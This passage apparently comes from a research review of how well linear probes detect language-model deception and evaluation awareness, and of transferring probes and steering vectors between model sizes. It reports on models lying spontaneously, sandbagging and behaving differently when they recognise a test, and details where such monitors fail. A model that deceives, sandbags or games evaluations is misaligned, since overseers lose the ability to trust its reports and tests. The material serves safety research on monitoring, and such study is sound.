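But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored 0.998 or more. The result for k = 1 shows only that the direction of greatest variance isn't the one that separates lies from honest replies. The same is true in the invented sycophancy data, where the first principal component of the eight fitting points is roughly x + 0.55y. It has an AUROC of 0.75, while x − y separates the replies perfectly.

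Kumar also looked for structure in the difference vectors, each of which is the activation for a deceptive reply minus the activation for its honest counterpart. Kumar flipped the signs of randomly chosen vectors, repeated this 1,000 times, and checked whether any principal component of the real vectors had more variance than in 95% of the flipped versions. No component did in any dataset. Kumar infers that deception is spread over many weak features that don't form a coherent subspace.

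This test could hardly have found anything, because principal components depend on the squares and products of each vector's entries, and flipping a vector's sign doesn't change these. For example, the difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) point in similar directions, and their mean squares along the two axes are 9 and 1. Flipping the second vector to (−3, 1) leaves both mean squares unchanged.

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. The paper doesn't say whether it did so here, but doing so would make the problem worse. Subtracting the original pair's average, (3, 0), removes the shared direction and leaves a largest variance of 1. The flipped pair's average is (0, 1), so subtracting it leaves the large entries in place, and the largest variance is 9. A consistent deception direction therefore makes the real data look weaker than the flipped data. In the paper's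 results, the ratio of the real first component to the threshold never exceeds 1.000, as expected from this effect.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

The transfer results are better evidence against a universal direction. A probe trained on one of the three datasets often failed on the other two. In the 27B model, the probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on the MASK examples, and the role-play probe had 0.222.

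To check whether the choice of layer explained the poor transfer, Kumar refitted each probe at the best layer for the target dataset, but this didn't help. The average transfer score was 0.663 at 12B and 0.574 at 27B, or 0.336 and 0.425 below the within-dataset scores. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions in larger models.

That conclusion is flawed because an AUROC of 0.147 doesn't indicate separation. Unrelated directions should give an AUROC of around 0.5, whereas 0.147 means that the probe ranked the honest reply higher in 85% of pairs. The probe detects something relevant to both datasets but points the opposite way in one of them, much like the reversed truth directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2. A monitor can't use this, because it would need labels from the new setting to know which way to read the score.

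The trend disappears if reversals, meaning transfer scores below 0.5, count as a relationship. The average distance of the scores from 0.5, in either direction, is 0.13 at 1B, 0.20 at 4B, 0.14 at 12B and 0.17 at 27B. The average scores don't fall steadily either. They are 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B.

The paper's transfer scores are also inconsistent. The layer analysis starts from scores of 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B, which are supposed to repeat the original measurements but are well above the original 0.58 and 0.42. The "best" layer for a target dataset is again the one that scores best on clean data, where many layers tie. A layer chosen for transfer might do better, as layer 34 apparently did for style.

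### Why an earlier study found nothing at 1.5 billion parameters

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a much steeper trend with model size. They tested linear probes on four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The probes performed near chance at 1.5B. Accuracy reached 70% to 80% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models and exceeded 90% in the 7B reasoning model.

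Yet the Gemma probe was almost perfect at 1B, likely because the probes had to distinguish different things. The choice of metric can't explain the result, because the Gemma probe was also 98% accurate.

Boxo and colleagues gave the model a question with two options and asked it to argue persuasively for one of them. They counted the argument as deceptive if that option was wrong. The prompt was the same either way and never told the model to lie, so the probe couldn't rely on an instruction. But the model is only lying if it knows the correct answer, and a 1.5B model often may not. It would then argue for the wrong option in the same way as for the right one, and there would be no lie for the probe to detect.

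On this reading, the rising accuracy partly reflects what the models know rather than how they represent deception. The gap between the two 7B models is consistent with this, since they differ in training but not in size. One could test this directly by first asking each model the questions neutrally, then comparing probes only on the questions it answers correctly.

*Rift* (2026) provides some support from the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It fitted a deception probe to pairs of honest answers and requested lies about 24 facts, and reports that the probe worked in this model and two other small ones. However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest prompts, and results were mixed when the lengths matched.

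Boxo and colleagues also counted deception directions. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. As with the truth directions of Yu and colleagues, the count may partly reflect the model's width. Still, it shows that other directions can carry the same information even after a probe has found one that works well.

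### Llama and Qwen models up to 405 billion parameters

The closest replication covers a far wider range of model sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They always probed the middle layer at the last token of the reply, which avoids the problem of picking a layer by its score.

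The main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples. Each system prompt includes a damaging fact, such as a data leak, which the truthful reply discloses and the deceptive reply conceals or denies. Humans or frontier models wrote the replies in advance, so models of all sizes processed the same text. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.98 in every model and tended to rise with size, more clearly for Llama than for Qwen. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the probes wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies in all models above 1 billion parameters.

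These results agree with the Gemma study on clean data, and they fit the explanation for the disagreement with Boxo and colleagues. In these experiments the prompt contains the truth, so even a very small model has access to it.

The probes again performed worse under distribution shift. Those that Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted to MASK and used on DolusChat wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful replies in the Qwen models at the same setting. The Llama probes transferred better. Larger model size didn't reliably help. When a probe fitted to a Llama model's own replies was used on the pre-written ones, its performance fell more at 70B than at 8B.

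Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported in *Telling FIBS* that probes improved as the underlying model grew. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and got their strongest results with probe architectures much larger than a linear probe.

### Deception without an instruction

Early work on strategic deception suggested that instructed lies might be good enough as training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a probe to Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model processed the same factual statement under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The fitting data left out the last few tokens, so the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement ended truthfully. The probe still detected deception in settings such as concealed insider trading and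 sandbagging, with AUROCs above 0.96, although it sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

Natarajan and colleagues got much worse results with the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B. AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and was only 0.518 for sandbagging. The two models belong to different families and each wrote its own replies, so the difference in size may not explain the gap in results.

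Probes fitted to each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so missing information was not the problem in the 9B model. Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, facts and token positions. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 71% of the variation in performance in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The choice among three layers explained only 3% in the smaller model and 6% in the larger, which is another reason to doubt that the layer alone explains the jump in the Gemma 3 study.

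Some models also lie without being asked to, which allows a more direct test. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues had Llama models write their own DolusChat replies, some with an added instruction to deceive and some without. The probes scored instructed lies above the truthful reply to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time. For spontaneous lies, the rate was 54% to 61% at 8B and 53% to 72% at 70B, depending on the data used to fit the probes. At the threshold in use, the probes caught 9% of spontaneous lies at 8B and 2% at 70B.

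The overall score doesn't show this failure. Across both kinds of lies, AUROC rose from 0.94 at 8B to 0.98 at 70B, but the test was also easier at 70B because spontaneous lies made up only 4% of the deceptive replies, compared with 9% at 8B.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some of the "deceptive" replies disclosed the damaging fact in nearly the same words as the truthful ones.

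Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found more encouraging results for Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts for spontaneous deception described a scenario with an incentive to deceive, and a judge model labelled the replies. A probe fitted to instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe fitted to spontaneous deception. The probe fitted to spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

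One explanation Luikham offers is that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that finds them also works in easier cases. This explanation also fits the Gemma results. A probe trained on spontaneous deception can't rely on an instruction to deceive, so it has to learn something about the deception itself. The mean-difference vectors for the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance, so the settings share part of their representation.

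The shared part was enough to detect deception but not to identify its type. When the probe trained on instructed replies classified replies as fabrication, omission or honesty, it correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

A probe fitted to spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. This suggests that the scenarios alone didn't reveal whether the model would deceive, which makes the good results on the replies more convincing. It also means that a linear monitor for this model would have to run on the reply as the model writes it.

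## Evaluation awareness: a disputed scaling law and a moving layer

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would with real users, or hide a dangerous skill by sandbagging. If evaluation awareness grew with model size according to a known scaling law, developers could measure it in small models to estimate how far to trust safety tests of much larger ones. A September 2025 paper claimed to have found such a law, and a June 2026 reply disputed it. Both used the same method, which is probably too unreliable to settle the question.

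### The shared method

Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor measurement because the question suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore looked at the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote multiple-choice questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and recorded the activations at the answer, once for "yes" and once for "no". This gave them a mean-difference vector for each layer, pointing from "no" to "yes". The two later studies used 203 of these yes/no pairs.

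Both answers follow the same question, so the vector contrasts admitting to a test with denying it. It doesn't directly contrast tests with real use.

The test data are 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half are artificial multiple-choice questions, labelled as tests, and half are real user requests, such as one for a lecture on the critical path method. The probe takes the dot product of the vector with the activations at every token of an item and averages the results. The experimenter calculates an AUROC for each layer and reports the best one, which for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.816, at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and random directions at the same layer scored 0.517.

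### The claim of a power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report 15 models from four families but name only ten outside the Qwen family, which they left out of the main analysis. They conclude that evaluation awareness follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to the parameter count raised to a fixed exponent. They show a smoothed trend line but give no exponent, so readers cannot calculate a forecast from the result.

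Their measure of awareness is the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, in either direction. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a power law would have to break down at some size. Reversed probes can also score highly on this measure. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports AUROCs for every layer of six models. For Phi-3 Medium, the highest is 0.73, but three layers have 0.22, which is further from 0.5. The measure would therefore choose one of those three, though such a layer is as useless to a monitor as the reversed deception probes. The table lists 47 layers for this model, which has only 40, so some values may belong elsewhere.

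Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3 but just two Llama models, two Phi-3 models and one GPT-OSS model, so only Gemma 3 could show a curve. Evaluation awareness didn't rise with size in Qwen, and they excluded that family because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions. That work was about mathematics benchmarks, and leaving out a family that contradicts the trend makes the law look more general than it is.

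Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed both studies and reported a correlation of 0.60 between size and score for the 15 models, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation in score. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.13 to 0.85. This is some evidence of an upward trend, but scores vary far too much around it for forecasting.

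### Eleven models in three families

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) sampled model sizes more densely, using six Qwen 2.5, three Gemma 2 and two Llama 3.2 models. Manek also asked each model to classify the same 400 items in one word, as "evaluation" or "deployment".

| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy of stated answers |
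|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
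| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As the models grow, the peak AUROC rises and falls in Qwen and only falls in Gemma 2. A model with 1 billion parameters has the highest score. Manek concludes that no universal power law holds. To check whether the models had memorised the benchmark, Manek gave them the first 60% of some questions and compared their continuations with the rest. The overlap was low in all three families, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the odd results in Qwen.

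Sampling error can't explain all of these differences either. With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the gap between Qwen 14B and 32B is well within sampling error. But the drop from 3B to 7B is about three standard errors, and the drop across Gemma 2 is more than four. These two drops would probably reappear with new items of the same kind.

It is also unclear what the probe measures. Manek builds the vector from activations at the answer token but applies it to all the tokens of a prompt, where the model hasn't answered anything. The sign of the score therefore has no clear meaning. Manek treats deployment as the positive class, so an AUROC of 0.873 means real requests usually score higher than tests on a vector that is supposed to point towards tests.

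### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Both studies chose the best layer and reported its score using the same 400 items. If the true AUROC were 0.70 at every layer, with a standard error of 0.026, the best of 20 layers with independent errors would score about 0.75 on average. Neighbouring layers share most of their errors, but Noël estimates that the models have between 4 and 45 effectively independent layers. Larger models tend to have more layers, so this bias could by itself make scores rise with model size.

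Choosing the best layer inflates the scores that Chaudhary and colleagues report, but it does not explain their trend. When Noël subtracted the expected gain from this choice, the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

Noël also compared the probes in four Qwen 2.5 models with directions that carry no information about testing. Noël built each direction by taking the "yes" minus "no" difference for each question, flipping its sign at random and averaging the results. When Noël chose the best layer, these directions' scores were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as those of Manek's probes. For Qwen 7B, they did better than the real probe under both prompt formats Noël tried. Manek's dip at 7B may therefore be statistically solid but provide no evidence about evaluation awareness.

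Meaningless directions can score well because the two kinds of test item look very different. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for one kind and "write" for the other. Texts that differ this much produce different activations along many directions. Nguyen and colleagues got reassuring results with random directions because they tested those directions only at the layer chosen for the real probe.

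### Does the signal move to earlier layers?

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. In Qwen 1.5B and 3B, the AUROC peaks near the end of the network, at a relative depth of 0.96 to 0.97. In the 14B and 32B models, it peaks in the first two layers, at 0.02 to 0.03. Gemma 2 27B also peaks earlier than the smaller Gemma 2 models. Manek cautiously suggests that small models detect tests from local cues that become linearly readable only after much processing. Larger models might instead form a more abstract representation of the whole context that is available in early layers.

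The opposite reading, that the probe is picking up surface wording, seems to fit such early peaks better. By Manek's definitions, the peak in Qwen 14B is at layer 1 of 48, and the probe reads the residual stream before that layer's attention block. At that point each token still has its starting vector, which depends only on that token, so averaging over a prompt's tokens amounts to a weighted word count.

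The mean-difference vector has the same problem. At this point, the activation at the answer token is just the starting vector of the letter A or B, so the "yes" average minus the "no" average is a multiple of the difference between the two letters. This mean difference would be zero if A and B each meant "yes" equally often, but that can't happen with 203 questions, because 203 is an odd number. Scaling the small remainder to length 1 makes it look like any other probe direction. An AUROC of 0.754 along this direction can't reflect an abstract grasp of context, because the model hasn't combined any words yet. If the layer numbering is off by one, the model has had only one layer to combine them.

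The position of the peak is also unstable. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 35 models. They found the peak of Gemma 2 9B at layer 4, whereas Manek's value corresponds to layer 41 of 42. In Qwen3-14B, they found it at layer 33 with the reasoning mode off and layer 6 with it on. The two modes use the same weights and had almost the same AUROC, so a prompt setting can move the peak as far as Manek's change in model size did.

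Probes fitted to labelled examples don't show the early peak. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports probe accuracy of 93% to 95% in three reasoning models of around 32 billion parameters, and probes on early layers were generally less accurate than probes on late ones. But these probes read passages of the models' own reasoning, so they may detect something different from a probe that reads a user's prompt.

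### Separating format from context

A better check has to include real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like conversation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built such a dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary probe, fitted to benchmark questions and casual user requests, classified 94.5% of real requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

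When Devbunova fitted a probe to all four combinations of format and context, the error on reformatted requests fell to 7.2%. This suggests that a format-independent signal exists, but the probe may have learned to identify the sources of the prompts instead. The new test prompts came from the same four sources as the fitting data, and the probe correctly classified all the conversational "tests", which were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and contain little that would reveal a test.

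Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's data to test the mean-difference method on ten Gemma models. On the usual 400 items, the peak AUROC of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models had risen from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, in line with the power-law claim. On the format-controlled prompts, the scores were 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, and the best layer moved later, from layer 8 in the 1B model to the last layers in the 4B and 12B models. Both the rise in awareness and the shift towards early layers could therefore depend on the test set.

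In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, Nayan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to some of the 400 items, and it kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions of others. They take this as evidence that the representation doesn't depend on format. But the alterations added instructions before or after the original text without changing its wording, so a classifier using only word counts might have done about as well.

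### The prompt can decide the trend

The 203 questions are only one way to build an evaluation-awareness vector. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each. Noël then built a vector from each pair in each of four Qwen 2.5 models and correlated its score with model size.

The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. One pair contrasted a monitored trial with an agent doing a live task, and its scores rose with model size. When Noël replaced the live task with a private chat, the scores fell with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in GPT-OSS-20B, whose peak score was much higher with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

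A correlation across only four models can easily be extreme by chance. But the trends for the 36 pairs largely reproduced when Noël split the test items in half, so each prompt pair seems to produce its own trend. Positive and negative trends also both appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Positive trends were more common in all three families, reaching 83% of the pairs in OLMo-2, so a real increase with size remains possible. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine or ten prompt pairs, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

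### Internal signals and stated answers

A model's internal signal can differ from its stated answers. In Manek's results, Qwen 1.5B and 3B have the highest AUROCs in their family, but their stated answers are no better than guessing. Gemma 2 2B gives the most accurate answers of any model, but its AUROC is lower than that of either of these Qwen models. The Llama 1B result is hard to use because the model gave a readable answer to only 60% of the items.

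Part of the gap comes from comparing the model's accuracy with the probe's AUROC. A model that always answers "evaluation" is 50% accurate even if it assigns that answer a higher probability for every real test than for any user request. AUROC ignores this bias, so a fairer comparison would calculate the model's AUROC from the probabilities it gives to the two words. The probe also had the advantage of using its best layer.

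Nayan and colleagues did calculate AUROCs for stated answers, using 500 conversations and 37 models. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Across models, the stated answers had almost no correlation with the probe scores (−0.11). Two good measures of the same ability would normally correlate, but the probe's problems could explain the mismatch without any hidden awareness.

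Larger models also give different reasons for their answers. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to explain their classifications and had another model sort the explanations. At least 90% of the explanations from models below 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details, compared with 60% to 66% from Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium. These two larger models more often recognised a benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. This fits Manek's idea that larger models understand the context more abstractly, though a model's stated reason may not match the computation that produced its answer.

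Stated answers also depend on wording, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) averages the answers to 20 different questions, three of which don't mention evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It compares their internal signals with how openly they express awareness of being tested, as judged by GPT-5.4.

### What a decisive study would hold fixed

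A decisive study would compare many sizes of one model family, all with the same post-training. It would use the same ten or more prompt pairs at each size and report every result, since an average could hide trends in opposite directions. The test items would need to pair each format with each context and come from sources not used in the fitting data.

The experimenter should fit and test the probe on the same kind of token and fix its sign in advance. They should either choose the layer on separate items or use the same relative depth throughout, as Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues did for deception. Putting meaningless directions through the same steps would show how much of the score comes from the procedure. A probe fitted to labelled examples would be a useful comparison.

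None of the studies above, which run up to September 2026, does all of this. Noël varied the prompts but scored them on the 400 items that a word counter can separate. Devbunova controlled the format but tested only one model. The disputed law covers models only up to 70 billion parameters, so a study meant to inform evaluations of frontier models would also have to include larger ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

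## Carrying a probe or steering vector from a small model to a large one

A developer who has no labelled examples for the largest model can try reusing a probe or steering vector from a smaller one. Researchers have successfully carried directions for sentiment, the truth of statements and a habit of double-checking from one model to another, using maps fitted on ordinary text. But none of the studies below carries a probe for deception, sycophancy or evaluation awareness into a larger model, which is what monitoring would require.

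### Four procedures called transfer

The word "transfer" can refer to four procedures, which need different access and different labels.

| Procedure | Access to the large model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recipe on the large model | Its activations on the labelled examples | Must be valid for the large model |
| Map the direction into the large model | Its activations on ordinary text, then during use | Small model only |
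| Map the large model's activations back to a reader built for the small model | Its activations on ordinary text, then during use | Small model only |
| Let the small model read the large model's text | Text only | Small model only |

Most of the studies in earlier sections repeat the same procedure on each model. This is the obvious choice whenever the labels depend only on the text. "Paris is in France" is true regardless of the model, so a developer can run the same labelled statements through both models and fit a probe on each.

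Mapping becomes useful when the label depends on what the model itself did or knew, and the large model rarely shows the behavior being labeled. In the lie-detection study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, for instance, the share of spontaneous lies was smaller in the 70B model than in the 8B model. It also costs far less to train a hidden flaw into a small model than into the largest one.

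Having a small model read the text is the only procedure that works without access to the large model's activations. A probe on the small model's activations scores the conversation much as an outside reader would, so it can find only what the text reveals. If the large model suspects it is being tested but writes nothing about it, the small model cannot detect that suspicion, though it may represent a suspicion of its own. The preference probes of Gilg and colleagues suggest that the text alone can leave something out.

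### Why a probe and a steering vector need different rules

To map between models A and B, an experimenter runs the same text through both and records pairs of activations. Regression then gives an affine map:

h_B ≈ M(A→B) h_A + b(A→B)

This needs no labels for the trait. Model stitching uses such a map to join part of one network to part of another.

A steering vector is a change in the activations. If A's activations move from h_A to h_A + δ_A, the mapped activations move by

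M(A→B)(h_A + δ_A) + b(A→B) − M(A→B)h_A − b(A→B) = M(A→B)δ_A

The offset cancels, so the rule for steering is δ_B = M(A→B)δ_A.

A probe turns activations into a score, so it has to start from B's activations and work backwards. A second map, fitted in the other direction, estimates h_A from h_B. Putting that estimate into the probe gives

w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (M(B→A)h_B + b(B→A)) = (M(B→A)ᵀw_A) · h_B + constant

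The rule for probes is therefore w_B = M(B→A)ᵀw_A. For a linear probe, mapping the direction forward with this rule is the same calculation as mapping the activations back.

Suppose both models have a width of 2, and an activation (a₁, a₂) in A always corresponds to (2a₁, 0.5a₂) in B. Steering with (1, 1) in A adds 1 to both entries. The same change in B adds 2 to the first entry and 0.5 to the second, so the steering vector becomes (2, 0.5). A probe with weights (1, 1) in A computes a₁ + a₂. In B, a₁ is half of the first entry and a₂ is twice the second, so the probe's weights become (0.5, 2). The steering vector and the probe weights were identical in A, but their cosine similarity in B is only 0.47.

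Converting a probe's weights with the rule for steering vectors can reverse its ranking of replies. Suppose a probe in model A has weights (1, 1) and scores two replies with activations (3, 1) and (1, 4) as 4 and 5. Model B doubles the first activation and halves the second, so the same replies have activations (6, 0.5) and (2, 2). Dividing the probe's weights by these scaling factors gives (0.5, 2), which keeps the scores at 4 and 5. Multiplying by the factors, as one would for a steering vector, gives (2, 0.5) and scores of 12.25 and 5, which puts the first reply ahead of the second.

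If the map only rotates the activations, both rules give the same vector, because the reverse of a rotation is its transpose. Maps between real models can be far from rotations. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and also tested each with the wrong rule. With the correct rule, probes moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors moved from Gemma to the other models lost almost all their effect under the probe rule. The wrong rule did much less damage between Llama and Qwen, so an experimenter who tested only that pair could easily miss the mistake.

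### Offsets and thresholds

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for steering vectors that includes the offset, but the offset should be left out, by the derivation above. If the offset in the invented example were (0, 10), the steering vector (1, 1) would become (2, 10.5) instead of (2, 0.5), and the opposite vector, (−1, −1), would become (−2, 9.5). The two results have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so steering towards a trait and steering away from it would push activations in nearly the same direction.

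The damage depends on the offset's size relative to the mapped vector, and the formula may not match the code used in the experiments. Other studies leave out the offset, and *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason that a direction has no origin.

For a probe, the offset adds the same constant to every score, so AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm threshold has to account for it. Even then, the old threshold may be wrong, because predictions from a least-squares regression vary less than the values they predict. If the map recovers half the variance of the probe's score, the mapped scores have about 71% of the original standard deviation. A threshold well above the average score would then raise fewer alarms than it did in the small model.

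### The idea of a shared feature space

Bello and colleagues explain why an affine map might work by assuming that models trained on the same data learn the same large set of features, and that each model stores a compressed copy of this set. If both models activate the same features with the same strengths, an affine map should relate their activations. They state the hypothesis for models that share a tokenizer and training data.

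The compression causes a problem when the target model is larger. Suppose the small model uses one direction for both sycophancy and warmth, while the large model has a direction for each. The map can send the small model's direction to only one direction in the large model, so the carried vector will probably be a mixture of the two traits. The map can be exact only if the small model's space contains everything the large one uses, which is unlikely if the large one is wider.

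A linear map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B cannot produce every direction in the larger model. The 2B model has a width of 2,304 and the 9B model has a width of 3,584, so the mapped directions all lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions.

As further evidence, Bello and colleagues used a linear map to predict the 2B model's 16,384 sparse autoencoder dictionary directions from those of the 9B model, entry by entry. They call the remaining error of about 114 strong evidence because it is far below the error for random matrices. But if every dictionary direction has length 1, as is usual, the total norm is 128, and a regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about 113 by chance. There was also no particular reason for entry 17 in one dictionary to match entry 17 in the other. Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from testing whether carried vectors and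 probes work.

### Language steering and text probes within one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They fitted the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original.

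As a first test, they ran text through the small model's early layers, mapped the activations into the larger model, and ran its later layers on the result. The combination never predicted text better than the small model alone. For Gemma it was worse. Its prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. So the maps can't supply what the larger model's early layers would have added.

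Simple probes still worked well. Chen and colleagues fitted dense linear probes on Pythia 70M for eight text-classification datasets, then applied them to activations from Pythia 160M after mapping those activations into the smaller model's space. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes fitted on the larger model. Probes that used a few dictionary features also beat random features on most datasets, but they did poorly on code and language tasks until the researchers retrained them on the larger model. They found the same pattern when they moved such probes from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters.

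The Gemma experiment tested steering. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English from the average on that language, and used the difference to make the model answer English prompts in that language. The next table shows the share of the 9B model's answers that were in the intended language, for some of the languages.

| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector carried from the 2B model |
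|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The carried vector produced the right language in 53% to 83% of answers for six languages and in at most 4% for twelve, a split that an average would hide. The larger model's own vector isn't always a good standard of comparison, because for French it hardly worked, probably for reasons unrelated to transfer.

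The failure on Greek is the most informative, because both models have a usable direction for Greek and the map still fails to connect them. A Greek vector worked in 85% of cases in the 2B model it came from, and the 9B model's own vector worked in 87%. Languages that are more frequent in OpenWebText, the corpus used to fit the maps, transferred better. A regression fitted on hardly any Greek is unlikely to map it accurately.

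Transfer could fail for a trait in the same way. Ordinary web text contains plenty of positive and negative sentiment, but presumably few cases of an assistant privately suspecting that it is being tested. An experimenter could fit the map on text that also includes conversations likely to bring out the trait. These conversations wouldn't need labels, since the map only has to match activations.

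Chat formatting can cause a similar failure. Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they transferred vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of Gemma-2. They suspect the cause was the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which the maps were not trained on. Persona vectors and many probes are computed from conversations with these tokens, so a map used to transfer a trait should probably be trained on text that includes them.

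### Refusal and other dispositions in Gemma-2

Bello and colleagues ran steering experiments that are more relevant to traits. They fitted maps between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using a mixture of web text and chat for the instruction-tuned versions. A vector that reduced refusals in one model had about the same effect when carried to the other, whether from 2B to 9B or from 9B to 2B. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, with 15 samples at each steering strength, so the experiments could have missed a moderate difference between carried and native vectors.

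They also used multiple-choice questions about a model's dispositions, such as whether it would say it can pursue its goals better in secret. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model favoured one answer over the other when steered with its own vector and when steered with the 2B model's. The two sets of scores correlated highly on most tasks.

This second result is weaker than it looks. Both scores include the 9B model's preference without any steering, which differs from question to question. At a steering strength of zero, the scores would be identical and the correlation would be 1, so at low strengths even a useless vector could produce a high correlation. Subtracting the unsteered preference first and comparing only the changes would be a better test.

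There is also contrary evidence on affine maps. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to carry steering vectors and, according to Bello and colleagues, reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the data used to derive the steering vectors, whereas Bello and colleagues used general text, so the maps had different amounts of information about the behaviour. One successful pair of Gemma models is not enough evidence to tell whether an affine map is usually sufficient.

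### Probes transfer better than steering vectors across families

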